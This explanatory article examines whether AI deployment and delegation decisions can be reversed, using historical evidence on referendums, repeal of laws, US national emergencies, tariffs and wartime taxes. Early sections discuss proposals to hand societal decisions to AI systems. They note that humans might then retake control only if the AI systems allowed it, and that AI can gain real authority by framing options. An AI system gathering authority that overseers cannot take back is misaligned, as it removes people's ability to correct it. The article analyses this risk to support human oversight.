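# Historical evidence on reversing temporary arrangements and deployed technologies

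## What it means to reverse a decision, and the claim that AI decisions can be revisited

Governments and companies often adopt a policy or a technology expecting that they can drop it later. For example, a legislature may grant emergency powers for the length of a war, or a firm may take on a supplier for a trial year. Some of these arrangements end on schedule, but others last for decades after the reason for them has gone.

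The same understanding appears in current arguments about artificial intelligence (AI). The revisiting claim is that people can change a decision to deploy AI, or to delegate to it, if the decision later proves mistaken. Delegation, or handoff, means letting AI systems make decisions that people used to make, whether formally or just in practice. The claim matters because a reversible decision needs less evidence to justify it than an irreversible one.

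### How people make the claim

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous essayist writing as a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought, argues that society should eventually hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems, since these could be more virtuous than people, better at hard judgments and much faster. The essay sets six conditions for this handoff. The systems must show strong evidence of alignment, meaning that they have no hidden motives of their own. They must be good at philosophy, have coherent preferences, and be intelligent enough for the decisions in question. They must have a record on lower-stakes tasks, such as running a company, followed by a period in which people make the big decisions in consultation with AI. They must also be willing to revise their own values, so that handoff does not lock in the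 values they hold at the time. If handoff comes early, the essay adds, some legal process comparable to a constitutional convention should let humans take back control.

Bentham's Bulldog replies to the objection that giving up power is irreversible by arguing that keeping it can be irreversible too, since humans have locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. Whether human control that may later pass to AI is safer than AI control that may later pass to humans depends on who holds the means of making the switch. According to the same essay, full handoff eventually requires giving AI systems control over the legal system, yet the proposed way back is a legal process. Humans could then retake power only if the systems running the law let them. The essay's remedy is to train the systems to worry about lock-in, so the way back depends on how well that training works.

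The philosopher William MacAskill starts from a different worry, that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a machine that can do any intellectual work a person can) could make commitments enforceable for ever. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), he proposes that major new laws and institutions carry reauthorization clauses, so that they lapse unless somebody renews them. The period could be 20 years, or the time computers take to do a set amount of computation, so that renewal would come due sooner if AI sped up society. MacAskill cites Thomas Jefferson, who told James Madison that every law naturally expires after 19 years, and the satellite organisation Intelsat, which began under interim agreements. He thinks the idea best suits decisions that nobody yet has the wisdom to make well, such as what rights to give AI systems. Such a clause changes what happens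 if nobody acts, but it does not by itself keep an alternative in working order until the clause falls due.

The wider argument became public in November 2026. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta had both publicly supported human control. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest that he favours surrendering free will, and said that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes". His answer also depends on the claim that AI decisions can be revisited, because voters cannot govern AI through decisions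 they can no longer change.

Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, gave a gloomier account of industry opinion, reported in The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). According to Ball, people in the industry share the expectation that AI will take over the steering of society because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. People who consider that outcome inevitable have little reason to invest in a way to reverse it.

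### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

How hard a delegation is to undo depends partly on what people gave up. *Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, distinguishes two kinds of handoff. In a trust-handoff, people put AI systems in a position to do them serious harm and rely on the systems not to. In a decision-handoff, AI systems make the decisions, either openly or with a human "in the loop" who approves whatever comes up. Both already happen on a small scale. A programmer who lets an AI model write most of a codebase, and would not spot a planted security hole, has made a trust-handoff. If the programmer also starts accepting the model's suggestions without weighing them, that is a decision-handoff too.

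The draft compares the large version to a child king with a trusted Grand Vizier. The king's word is still law, but anyone who wants to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour should study the vizier. The king can formally end this arrangement at any time, but he might not be able to run the kingdom without the vizier. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished between formal and real authority, and *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies their distinction to AI: a system that draws up the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off.

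Readers of the handoff draft found the idea of trust-handoff hard to define. One commenter pointed out that a company's employees could wreck it if they all acted together, yet it would be odd to say that the shareholders had handed off trust to them. The same commenter doubted that anyone will ever make a decision that feels clearly like handing off trust. If that doubt is right, it weakens the claim that AI decisions can be revisited, because delegation that builds up through many small acceptances has no decision date and never comes up for review at a meeting.

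### Four senses of reversal

People use "reversing a decision" to mean four different things: ending the legal authority for an arrangement, stopping its use, restoring the capability that came before it, and undoing its effects.

Suppose a hospital lets an AI system read its chest scans without a radiologist's check. Four years later, an audit finds that the system has been missing a rare kind of tumour. In a single meeting, the board withdraws the system's authority to sign off scans, and technicians switch it off that evening. But six of the hospital's eight radiologists have left and the two who stayed are out of practice, so the hospital needs perhaps three years of hiring and retraining before it can read scans as well as it used to. The patients whose tumours were missed never get the lost time back. Whether the hospital has reversed its decision depends on whether "reverse" means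 withdrawing the system's authority or also undoing the effects of having granted it.

The timing of a reversal also matters. A decision is reversible in principle if there is a lawful and workable way to undo it. It is reversed in fact when somebody undoes it, and reversed in time when they do so before it causes lasting harm. The hospital's decision was reversible in principle from the first day, and the board did reverse it, but too late for some of the patients. An advocate who says that society can always revisit a choice is promising only that the choice can be undone, though a listener may well take this as a promise that somebody will undo it in time.

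A decision can also stay reversible forever without anyone reversing it. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that in some of the central cases of lock-in, those in power could change their views and alter the society, but don't.

Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of how institutions keep control over the AI they adopt, notes that an institution may have a credible way to correct itself and never need it. A low rate of reversal is therefore weak evidence of lock-in unless people had also come to think that the decisions were wrong. And a project may be cancelled more because of a budget cut than because anyone learned something.

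### The five premises

Set out in full, the revisiting claim needs five things to be true:

1. Someone will notice the mistake.
2. Someone will still hold the authority to change course, and will use it.
3. The alternative will still exist, or people will be able to rebuild it.
4. Those who must act will bear the cost.
5. The change will come before lasting harm.

The claim fails in any case where even one of these premises fails. Tran draws a partly similar list from the literature on digital sovereignty: institutions must retain relevant knowledge, pass it on, protect people who challenge a decision, authorise corrections and preserve a feasible alternative. This list closely covers the first three premises but has no separate entry for who pays or how long the correction takes, and both can determine whether a decision can be reversed in practice.

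Noticing (premise 1) is harder than it sounds. Trade secrets can keep outsiders from inspecting a system, and employees may keep quiet to protect their jobs, so a deployment can look successful because the evidence against it never reached anyone who could act. Delegation to AI adds another difficulty. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) points out that people usually have to commit before they know which problems will arise, and that a more capable system changes which problems arise. Reviewers may later find that the old way of working never faced the current cases, so they have no fair comparison.

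Tran uses two hypothetical hospitals to distinguish authority (premise 2) from alternatives (premise 3). In one, an oversight committee can order a system suspended, but the hospital has no safe fallback. In the other, switching systems would be technically easy, but no responsible body has to consider a well-founded complaint. Neither hospital can correct its mistake, and each would need a different remedy.

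Some management research treats revisiting as the turning of a dial. In *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026), the action an organisation carries out is a weighted average of the AI system's recommendation and that of an independently validated reference process:

executed action = α × (AI recommendation) + (1 − α) × (reference recommendation)

At α = 1 the organisation delegates fully, and at α = 0 it ignores the AI system. It can revisit the decision to delegate by lowering α, provided it still has a working reference process to use instead. If it has let that process lapse because α stood near 1 for years, it can still set α to 0, but it will have nothing to carry out. This is why Tran counts a tested migration, a funded continuity plan and retained expertise as good evidence that an alternative survives, and treats a list of other vendors or a contractual right to terminate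 as weaker evidence.

Several terms from economics and the sciences describe how decisions become harder to reverse. Path dependence means that earlier choices affect which later ones are available and how difficult or expensive they are. Lock-in is path dependence so strong that a worse option persists although people know of a better one. A switching cost is the money, time or compatibility someone loses by moving from one option to another. In Tran's example, an organisation that leaves its cloud computing provider may have to rewrite applications for a new interface, transfer large datasets, replace its identity and monitoring services, and retrain its staff. Hysteresis is a change that persists after its cause has gone, because returning to the earlier state requires better conditions than staying in it would have. The imaginary hospital might have kept its radiologists in practice with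 a modest number of unassisted scans each week, but rebuilding the lost skill takes years of recruitment and teaching.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck argued in 1994, as *Metis AI* (2026) recounts, that making an irreversible commitment with an uncertain outcome, when the commitment could be delayed, is equivalent to exercising a financial option, because it gives up the chance to wait and learn. Suppose that a system costs 100 to install and will prove to be worth either 180 or 60, with even odds, and that a year's wait will show which. Ignoring the first year's earnings, installing now brings an expected gain of 20, while waiting and installing only if the system proves to be worth 180 brings 40 (half of 80). Waiting is therefore better, even though installing now is profitable on average. If the seller offers a full refund, however, installing now also brings 40, plus the first year's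 earnings, so there is no longer a reason to wait. The claim that AI decisions can be revisited plays the same role as the refund in arguments for early deployment, but each premise of the claim that fails reduces how much of a loss could be recovered.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave the best-known account of why correction tends to come late. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that while a technology is still easy to change, people do not know enough about its harms to justify changing it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells his example of the car. In 1908 it was easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the trouble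 with lead in gasoline. Decades later everybody could see the problems, but so many other technologies had developed around the car that changing it meant changing them too. For the revisiting claim, this means that people fail to notice the problem early on (premise 1), and by the time they do, the cost of reversal (premise 4) has risen.

Collingridge thought that better forecasting would not solve this. He advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the damage is small, and they can repair it at little expense. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling (2018) explain that decision-makers should keep several technical options open and look for a low control cost, which is the cost of applying a remedy once a decision proves mistaken. Where they can't know that cost in advance, they should choose options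 with low fixed costs, so that an error wastes less. The warning signs of an inflexible technology are long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Collingridge also saw competition as an obstacle, since rival firms or states tend to rush to develop one option and stop exploring the others.

Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that nobody can decide how much of it to buy without forecasting how frequent and severe the mistakes will be. Collingridge had said such forecasts were unavailable. When a problem is urgent, the less flexible route may be the reasonable one. Collingridge held that one can judge a system's flexibility from the system itself, without predicting how it will interact with its surroundings. That seems right, but it only lets a buyer rank two systems by flexibility, not work out how much extra to pay for the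 more flexible one. Croy proposes a more modest rule, that some of the options under development should always be easy to correct. The imaginary hospital could have followed it by leaving one ward's scans to its radiologists.

Regulation since 1980 has gone better than the dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that the tension between knowledge and control is real but far from disabling. Regulators have done well where harm occurs in a familiar way, even if the technology is new, because a pollutant behaves the same way whatever machine emits it. They have also done well where a few competent operators run dangerous equipment with layers of safeguards, as in civil aviation. They have struggled with newly discovered mechanisms of harm, with risks that depend on how people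 respond to a technology, and with technologies so loosely defined that rules fail to cover what they should. The article puts AI in this last group.

Even in the successful cases, control usually came late. Millions of polluting cars were on the roads before anyone began to clean them up. The article counts such a delayed response as a success only if nature suffers no sudden collapse or irreversible damage before the rules take effect.

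## How often laws and programmes are undone

People usually credit the economist Milton Friedman with the maxim that nothing is so permanent as a temporary government programme. If the maxim were generally true, a promise to revisit an arrangement would be worth little.

Anecdotes can't show how often programmes end, because of survivorship bias, the error of judging only from the cases that lasted. A programme that ended after four years has no staff, budget or critics, and few people remember it. In a conversation published by the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, the political scientist Eric Patashnik said that people think government programmes are immortal because they look at Social Security and the interstate highways, and don't see the duller programmes that ended. The benefit expansions that Congress made during the COVID-19 pandemic are one counterexample. Many commentators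 expected them to last, but Congress soon rolled nearly all of them back.

A fair test requires choosing decisions without regard to how they turned out, then following every one. Researchers have done this for state referendums and federal programmes, but most of the measures they followed were never meant to be temporary. They therefore tested a broader version of the maxim, that governments rarely stop what they have started.

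### Narrow wins and narrow losses

Even a complete list doesn't show why laws last. If most of the laws passed in 1920 are still in force, that may be because they are hard to remove or because voters still want them. To tell which, a researcher needs to compare them with policies that were just as popular in 1920 but did not become law.

Zach Freitas-Groff, then an economist at Stanford University, found a comparison group in close votes. According to his abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023), he traced the history of more than 800 policies that went to close referendums in US states since 1900. He counted a vote as close if it fell within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passage, usually 50%. His method, a regression discontinuity design, compares cases just above a cut-off with cases just below it. A measure that won 50.4% of the vote and one that won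 49.6% had practically the same support, and bad weather or a different race on the same ballot could have reversed either result. As groups, narrow winners and narrow losers should therefore be alike except that the winners became law, so a large difference between them decades later is probably an effect of passage.

Freitas-Groff estimated that passing a referendum raises the chance that the policy is in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later by over 40 percentage points. Many narrowly defeated proposals became law in the first years or decades after the vote, but the pace then slowed. Analysts estimating the value of policy campaigns had often assumed that a victory keeps a policy in force for about five extra years. Freitas-Groff estimated that the average is probably at least 100 years. He found similar persistence in smaller samples of congressional legislation and of referendums outside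 the United States, although proposals that failed in Congress often passed later in a weaker form.

### What a 40-point gap implies about repeal

The 40-point figure is the gap between the share of narrow winners still in force and the share of narrow losers that have since passed, so it doesn't show how often laws are repealed. The gap would be 40 points in a state where, after a century, 95% of narrow winners are still in force and 55% of narrow losers have since passed. It would also be 40 points in a state where those figures are 45% and 5%. The first state would have repealed 5% of its narrow winners, and the second 55%.

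To learn about repeal one needs the levels as well as the gap, and Freitas-Groff gives them for the hundredth year:

| Result of the vote | In force just after the vote | In force 100 years later | Share whose status changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow win | All | Just under 80% | Just over 20% |
| Narrow loss | None | Just under 40% | Just under 40% |

About one in five of the policies that narrowly passed was no longer in force after a century, an average of 0.2% to 0.3% a year. Some of these had simply become obsolete, and the gap widened when Freitas-Groff excluded policies of that kind. A count at the end of the century also misses any law that a state repealed and later restored.

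The gap shows how loosely state law follows current opinion. Policies that narrowly passed and those that narrowly failed began with the same support, and opinion on both should have changed in much the same way since, so contentment with existing law cannot explain the gap. If state law simply tracked what voters now want, the two groups would have converged. Yet for something like 40% of these questions, the law a century later still depends on which way a few votes went. Unless today's voters are indifferent, one of the two possible results in each such case goes against their wishes.

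These estimates apply most directly to measures that split the public evenly. For more popular ones, Freitas-Groff ran a simulation that held voters' support fixed and let chance decide whether each measure passed. Among measures with support above 55%, the effect of passage after 100 years was about 25% smaller, which would reduce a 40-point gap to about 30 points. The gap shrinks because popular proposals that fail once tend to pass eventually.

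### Why the question does not come back

Freitas-Groff's explanation is that people stop paying attention. Interest in any issue rises and falls, and a measure tends to reach the ballot when interest is unusually high. Afterwards interest drifts back towards its normal level. If nobody acts, a policy that passed stays in force and one that failed stays unadopted.

There is indirect but fairly good evidence that policies are more likely to be reconsidered when they attract attention. Policies that had more news coverage before the election season, or that directly affected more people, were less persistent. A rival explanation for persistence is that most of these policies are too trivial for anyone to bother changing. If so, more important policies should be less persistent, but neither Freitas-Groff's own ratings of each policy's importance nor official forecasts of its cost predicted how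 long the effect of the vote lasted. He also found no sign that voters came to like policies more after living with them. Persistence was similar across topics and across the political spectrum.

This places the weak point of the revisiting claim between noticing a mistake (premise 1) and using the authority to correct it (premise 2). The voters of these states never lost their authority, and in many cases somebody must have known that a law was working badly, but no group was willing to take the question up again. People tend to promise a review while an issue has wide attention, and the review falls due when the issue has much less.

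### Whether "no" is easier to revisit than "yes"

In Freitas-Groff's data, narrow rejections were almost twice as likely as narrow approvals to have changed status after a century. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, made the same kind of comparison over the first few years after a vote. They studied 1,640 local referendums on funding open-land preservation, held in 1,031 US municipalities between 1988 and 2012.

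Within five years, municipalities that had narrowly rejected a proposal held 0.47 more follow-up referendums on average than those that had narrowly approved one, and passed 0.28 more. Gill and colleagues take this to mean that nearly half of the municipalities try again after a narrow failure and more than a quarter succeed. The difference in referendums held had already reached 0.3 within the first year, so campaigners try again quickly. When the first proposal failed by less than 10 points, the next one did about 11 points better. Voters may have got used to the idea, or the first result may just have been unusually bad and the next one ordinary.

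The study is weaker evidence on reversal than it looks. It measures only a difference between two groups, so part of the 0.47 may come from winners holding fewer votes, because a town that has just raised money for land has less reason to ask for more. It is also unclear from the records whether a second vote concerned the same land as the first. More importantly, the records list only proposals to acquire or preserve land, so they can include reversals of rejections but not of approvals. Gill and colleagues show that a narrow defeat is often temporary, but the comparison with approvals depends entirely on Freitas-Groff's figures.

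The political scientist Jordan Ragusa, in *Undoing Past Policies*, argues that repealing a law is harder than enacting one, even though the procedure is the same. Sponsors of a new law can adjust its terms and trade votes until they have a majority. Sponsors of a repeal have little to bargain with, because the only alternative they can offer is the situation before the law. By then the law also has beneficiaries, who would feel its removal as a loss and lobby to keep it. The party that passed the law will defend it as part of its record, whether or not it works.

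The argument about beneficiaries seems to conflict with Freitas-Groff's finding that policies do not build their own support. Both could be right about different kinds of policy, since federal programmes often pay people who know they receive the money, while many ballot measures pay nobody in particular.

About 60% of narrow referendum rejections still stood a century later, which partly supports Bentham's Bulldog's point that keeping power in human hands can also be irreversible. But the referendum evidence also suggests that a society is more likely to reconsider if it declines to delegate a decision than if it agrees to delegate it, because the people who wanted the change can propose it again.

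### How often federal programmes and statutes end

*After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) disputes the view that federal programmes cannot be ended, and finds that terminations and restructurings are common. A University of Chicago article, *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*, describes research on all 2,059 federal programmes established between 1971 and 2003. It reports that in each of its first ten years, a programme had a 4 to 5% chance of being altered or ended, and a 1% chance of ending outright.

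Compounded over the decade, those rates mean that between a third and two-fifths of programmes change substantially or disappear, but slightly under 10% end. A programme that is revisited is therefore more likely to be amended than ended. After about ten years a programme becomes steadily safer, partly because interest groups and its own bureaucracy have had time to grow around it.

Repeals of major laws are rarer. Ragusa and Birkhead (2015), in *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization*, catalogued 89 that took place between 1877 and 2012, or about 1.3 for each two-year Congress. This count can't be turned into a rate without knowing how many major laws Congress could have repealed. Ragusa offers a better measure of difficulty. He and Birkhead sorted every bill introduced over a 60-year period into reauthorisations, amendments, appropriations, repeals and new laws. Repeals were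 the least likely to pass either chamber, even after allowing for other differences between the bills. Repeals were most likely to succeed within ten years of the original law and much less likely after that, which fits the pattern for programmes.

A law can be undone without being formally repealed. Courts can strike it down, and Congress can withhold its funding or let its authorisation expire. According to LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation?* (2015), tax laws are among those Congress is most likely to repeal, and it often repeals wartime laws soon after the war ends. Wartime laws are probably the closest thing in the dataset to Friedman's temporary programmes, so their quick repeal counts against his maxim.

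The causes of repeal matter as much for premise 1 as its frequency. Ragusa reports little evidence that Congress repeals laws because they are defective. The best predictors are the majority party's unity and its recent return to power after a long absence, when it has a backlog of its rivals' laws to remove. When the Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 elections, after decades without controlling both, a rise of one standard deviation in their unity increased the predicted chance of repeal by 208%. For a party that had controlled both chambers throughout the previous decade, extra unity made no difference. Changes to programmes also clustered around changes of party control, including Ronald Reagan's first year as president. This evidence suggests that noticing a mistake seldom leads to repeal unless different people have since taken charge.

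Public attention doesn't guarantee repeal either. In *Intensity, Geography, and Time*, Mayhew and Yan (2025) used newspaper coverage to identify the three great drives since 1900 to repeal a domestic measure passed by Congress. One succeeded when a constitutional amendment in 1933 ended the ban on alcohol, which the states had ratified as an earlier amendment in 1919. Another targeted a clause of the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947 that lets states pass "right-to-work" laws, which labour unions oppose. The Democratic Party called for repeal of all or part of the act in nine of its platforms between 1948 and 1980, but the clause is still law.

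The third target was the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law of 2010. Republicans voted against it more than fifty times and promised for years to repeal it. In 2017 they controlled both chambers of Congress and the presidency, so they had the authority that premise 2 requires, but they managed only to cut the penalty for going without insurance to zero. Ragusa and Birkhead (2020), in *Congress in Reverse*, attribute the failure to divisions within the party over the issue.

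## Emergency powers and wartime taxes

Emergency powers and wartime taxes are a fairer test of Friedman's maxim than referendum measures and federal programmes, because governments justify them with a crisis that everyone expects to end. They are mainly relevant to premise 2, which concerns the authority and willingness to change course.

### The exit problem

Most constitutions set out who may declare an emergency and on what grounds, but cover who must end it in much less detail. Johnson calls this the exit problem in *Permanent Emergency*. The drafters assume that normal government will return once the danger has passed, so they provide no way to force its return.

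The power to end an emergency usually lies with the head of the government that is using the emergency powers. A leader who ends the emergency gives up convenient powers and takes the blame if the danger returns, while renewing it has almost no downside. Officials also start to base ordinary policies on the emergency's legal authority, so ending the emergency would end those policies too. Israel has been in a state of emergency since its founding in 1948. According to Johnson, the Knesset, its parliament, keeps extending the emergency partly because other legal measures are valid only while it lasts.

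### How renewal became routine in the United States

In December 1950 President Harry Truman declared a national emergency over the Korean War. Presidents were still using it two decades later to fight in Vietnam. They could also use older powers. When Senator Frank Church tried to cut off money for the war's expansion into Cambodia in 1970, the defence secretary warned that the Pentagon could pay for ground operations under the Feed and Forage Act. The Conference Board's *Policy Backgrounder* explains that this Civil War-era law let the cavalry buy feed for its horses if money ran out while Congress was away.

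In 1973 the Senate set up a special committee, with Church as one of its two chairmen, to find out how much of this authority had accumulated. The committee listed 470 powers that Congress had granted in past crises and never withdrawn. It also found four emergencies still in force. *What Is a National Emergency, and How Often Do Presidents Declare Them?* (Little, 2025) identifies these as Truman's, Franklin Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933 and two of Richard Nixon's.

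Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which ended all four emergencies and changed the default rule for new ones. According to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*, a declaration under the Act expires after a year unless the president publishes a renewal notice. Little writes that the law's supporters did not foresee that presidents might keep renewing old emergencies for decades.

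The oldest U.S. national emergency still in effect dates from November 1979, when Jimmy Carter declared it in response to the seizure of American hostages in Iran. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but Donald Trump extended the emergency for another year on November 3, 2026. He justified the extension in a four-paragraph notice, the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026), by stating that relations with Iran had "not yet normalized". Two months earlier, he had also renewed the emergency that George W. Bush declared after the attacks of September 11, 2001, as Zhang (2026) reported in *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*.

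The fullest count comes from the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, a running list kept by a policy institute at New York University's law school. By late June 2026 it contained 91 declarations. The status notes beside them give these totals:

| Status in late June 2026 | Declarations |
|---|---|
| In force after at least one renewal | 44 |
| In force and less than a year old | 3 |
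| Formally ended by a president or Congress | 33 |
| Expired, or apparently never renewed | 5 |
| Unclear from the notes | 6 |

Other counts differ by a few, mainly because some orders are hard to classify. The Conference Board put the number in force at 52 in June 2025.

Very few emergencies have ended because a president didn't renew them by the yearly deadline. Barack Obama's 2009 swine flu emergency seems to have lapsed this way. But when an emergency over Russian uranium expired in 2013, Obama had already declared a new one that protected the same property. In 2018 Donald Trump renewed an emergency over Iranian oil two months late, so it technically lapsed, but presidents have kept renewing it since.

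Emergencies have also become harder to end. Nine of the 29 that presidents declared before 2001 lasted at least 15 years, compared with 12 of the 17 declared from 2001 to 2010. Some of the early ones only kept export controls in force, but the difference remains when all declarations of that type are excluded, with nine of 24 lasting that long in the earlier period and 11 of 16 in the later one.

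Congress has ended only one emergency on the list, the one for Covid-19, in April 2023. The original Act let a majority of both chambers end an emergency without the president's agreement. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress could not use this kind of legislative veto, and in 1985 Congress amended the Act to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Congress passed two such resolutions in 2019 against Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and he vetoed both. A president can therefore keep an emergency going by signing a renewal each year, while Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers to end it against the president's wishes. The Act also requires Congress to consider every six months whether each emergency should end, but Congress ignored this requirement for some forty years.

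Presidents have ended emergencies that their rivals declared. Joe Biden ended Trump's border emergency on his first day in office, and Trump restored it on the first day of his second term. Biden also ended Trump's emergency over the International Criminal Court, and Trump later restored it. Trump ended Biden's emergency over the West Bank on the day he returned to office. This pattern resembles Ragusa's finding that Congress repeals laws mostly after a change of party control.

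Renewing an emergency is not necessarily a mistake. Most of these emergencies are the legal basis for economic sanctions, and many people would defend the sanctions on Iran today. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center told Little that the 1979 emergency continues because the government still wants those sanctions, although the hostage crisis is long over. Congress could have put the sanctions into ordinary legislation at any time in the past 47 years, and voters could then have judged them as a lasting policy. Even if the sanctions are worth keeping, the yearly decision about whether an emergency still exists has failed.

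### What the 2026 tariff ruling ended

Most of the emergencies still in force rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president regulate trade and freeze assets in response to a foreign threat. In 2025 Trump declared that America's trade deficits were such a threat, and used the Act to put tariffs on goods from almost every country. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the Act does not authorize the president to impose tariffs.

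On the day of the ruling, Trump ordered officials to stop collecting the duties he had imposed under nine executive orders, but his order stated that the emergencies behind them "remain in effect" (Federal Register, *Ending Certain Tariff Actions*, 2026). A month later he renewed the trade-deficit emergency for another year (Federal Register, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Trade Practices*, 2026). Hillman, in *The Supreme Court Clipped Trump’s Tariff Powers—and Opened New Trade Battlefronts*, points out that the justices never considered whether a trade deficit half a century old could be an "unusual and extraordinary threat". The president also kept his powers under the Act to impose embargoes, sanctions and asset freezes.

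The tariffs' effects were harder to undo. The government had refunded $81 billion by mid-July, according to China Daily's *US government refunds $81b in illegal tariffs* (2026). But refunds go to the importer named in the customs paperwork, and a shopper who paid more for the same goods has no claim to a refund.

Within hours of the ruling, Trump announced a replacement, a 10% tariff under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. Tariffs under that section expire after 150 days unless Congress extends them. Congress did not, and the tariff ended in July. In December, Bramwell (2026) reported in *Trump’s Expired Tariffs Face Suit for $31 Billion in Refunds* that importers were suing to recover what they had paid.

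Both the trade-deficit emergency and the Section 122 tariff had expiry dates. The president could extend the emergency alone, and did, but he needed Congress to extend the tariff, and the tariff lapsed. This is only one pair of cases, and other factors complicate the comparison, since midterm elections were approaching and the administration had a substitute for the tariff. A week before the deadline, Wiseman (2026) reported in *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall* that trade lawyers expected larger and more durable tariffs under another section of the 1974 law. Still, the contrast suggests that an expiry date constrains a government much more when somebody else has to approve the extension. A yearly review of an AI deployment would have the same weakness as the National Emergencies Act if the department that relied on the system could renew the deployment alone.

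### Emergencies in other countries

Christian Bjørnskov, Stefan Voigt and Mahdi Khesali examined 853 declarations of emergency around the world in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (2022) and classed 115, about 13%, as unlawful. Some of these ran longer than the constitution allowed, but others had different legal faults, so fewer than 13% of all the emergencies were unlawfully long. A government can also prolong an emergency lawfully. The American emergency over Iran has lasted 47 years under rules that permit each renewal. The study is therefore better evidence about whether governments obey the rules for ending emergencies than about whether those rules bring emergencies to an end.

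In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney compared 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to decline during a state of emergency than at other times. If the risk in an ordinary year were 4%, it would be 7% in a year of emergency.

Part of that difference may have causes other than emergency powers. Governments declare emergencies during wars, riots and economic collapse, any of which can damage a democracy whether or not the government takes special powers. A leader who already intends to weaken the courts may also be quicker to declare an emergency. Researchers can adjust for crises they can measure, but not easily for a leader's intentions. To isolate the effect of the powers, they would need pairs of countries facing the same threat under similar leaders, where only one country declared an emergency. The correlation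 matters for premise 2 even if it isn't causal, because it means the institutions that ought to end an emergency are often weakening while it is in force.

In terms of the four senses of reversal, France ended the original legal authority for its emergency powers but not their use. After the terrorist attacks of November 2015, the president, François Hollande, declared a state of emergency for 12 days, and Parliament kept extending it for two years. Just before it expired in 2017, Johnson writes, Parliament moved several of the emergency measures into ordinary law. Officials kept the power to restrict people's movements without a warrant, close places of worship and set up security perimeters. Parliament had put a time limit on the main measures but removed it in 2021. A count of formal declarations alone would record France as a successful exit.

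Johnson offers Germany as a partial counterexample, because its constitution separates four types of emergency, requires the legislature's approval and gives parliament the main responsibility for ending them. But Germany has never declared a state of defence, the gravest of the four, so nobody knows how well the rules for ending an emergency would work after a war.

### The ratchet and displacement effects

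Economists have asked a related question about the size of government. A ratchet is a toothed wheel that turns one way and catches when it starts to slip back. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs used it as a metaphor for growth in government during a crisis that is only partly undone afterwards. He divided the process into five stages:

1. Before the crisis, government grows at its normal rate.
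2. When the crisis begins, people demand action, and government expands quickly.
3. Government stays near its peak while the crisis lasts.
4. After the crisis, government shrinks, but not all the way.
5. Normal growth resumes from a higher level than government would otherwise have reached.

Higgs's argument depends on the fourth stage, retrenchment. He thought it stops early because new agencies and their clients defend what they have, courts have accepted the new powers as lawful, and the public has come to see a larger government as normal. He cared more about the scope of government's powers than about its spending. For instance, Roosevelt used the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 to close the banks in peacetime in 1933. Congress did not put peacetime emergencies under a separate law until 1977, when it passed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which Trump used for his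 tariffs.

Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman had proposed a similar theory, the displacement effect, in *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom* (1961). They argued that in quiet times, people have a settled idea of how much tax is tolerable, which holds spending below what governments would like. During a war, they accept much higher taxes. When it ends, the new level no longer seems shocking, so the government can keep much of the revenue and spend it on something else. War also exposes social problems that people had overlooked, which gives the government new things to spend the money on.

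Peacock and Wiseman's British figures fit this account. Public spending was about 12% of national output before the First World War and about 24% in the late 1920s. But much of the increase paid for interest on war debt and pensions for veterans and widows. The war created these obligations, and the government would have had to meet them even if people's views of what tax was tolerable had not changed.

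### Three wartime taxes

The early history of the British income tax contradicts both theories. William Pitt introduced the tax in 1799 to pay for the war against France. Parliament dropped it during a brief peace in 1802 and brought it back when fighting resumed the next year. After Waterloo, ministers wanted to keep it at half the rate, but many people petitioned against it, and in 1816 the House of Commons voted it down by 238 to 201. Members also ordered the tax records destroyed. More than a decade of paying the tax had evidently not made people accept it.

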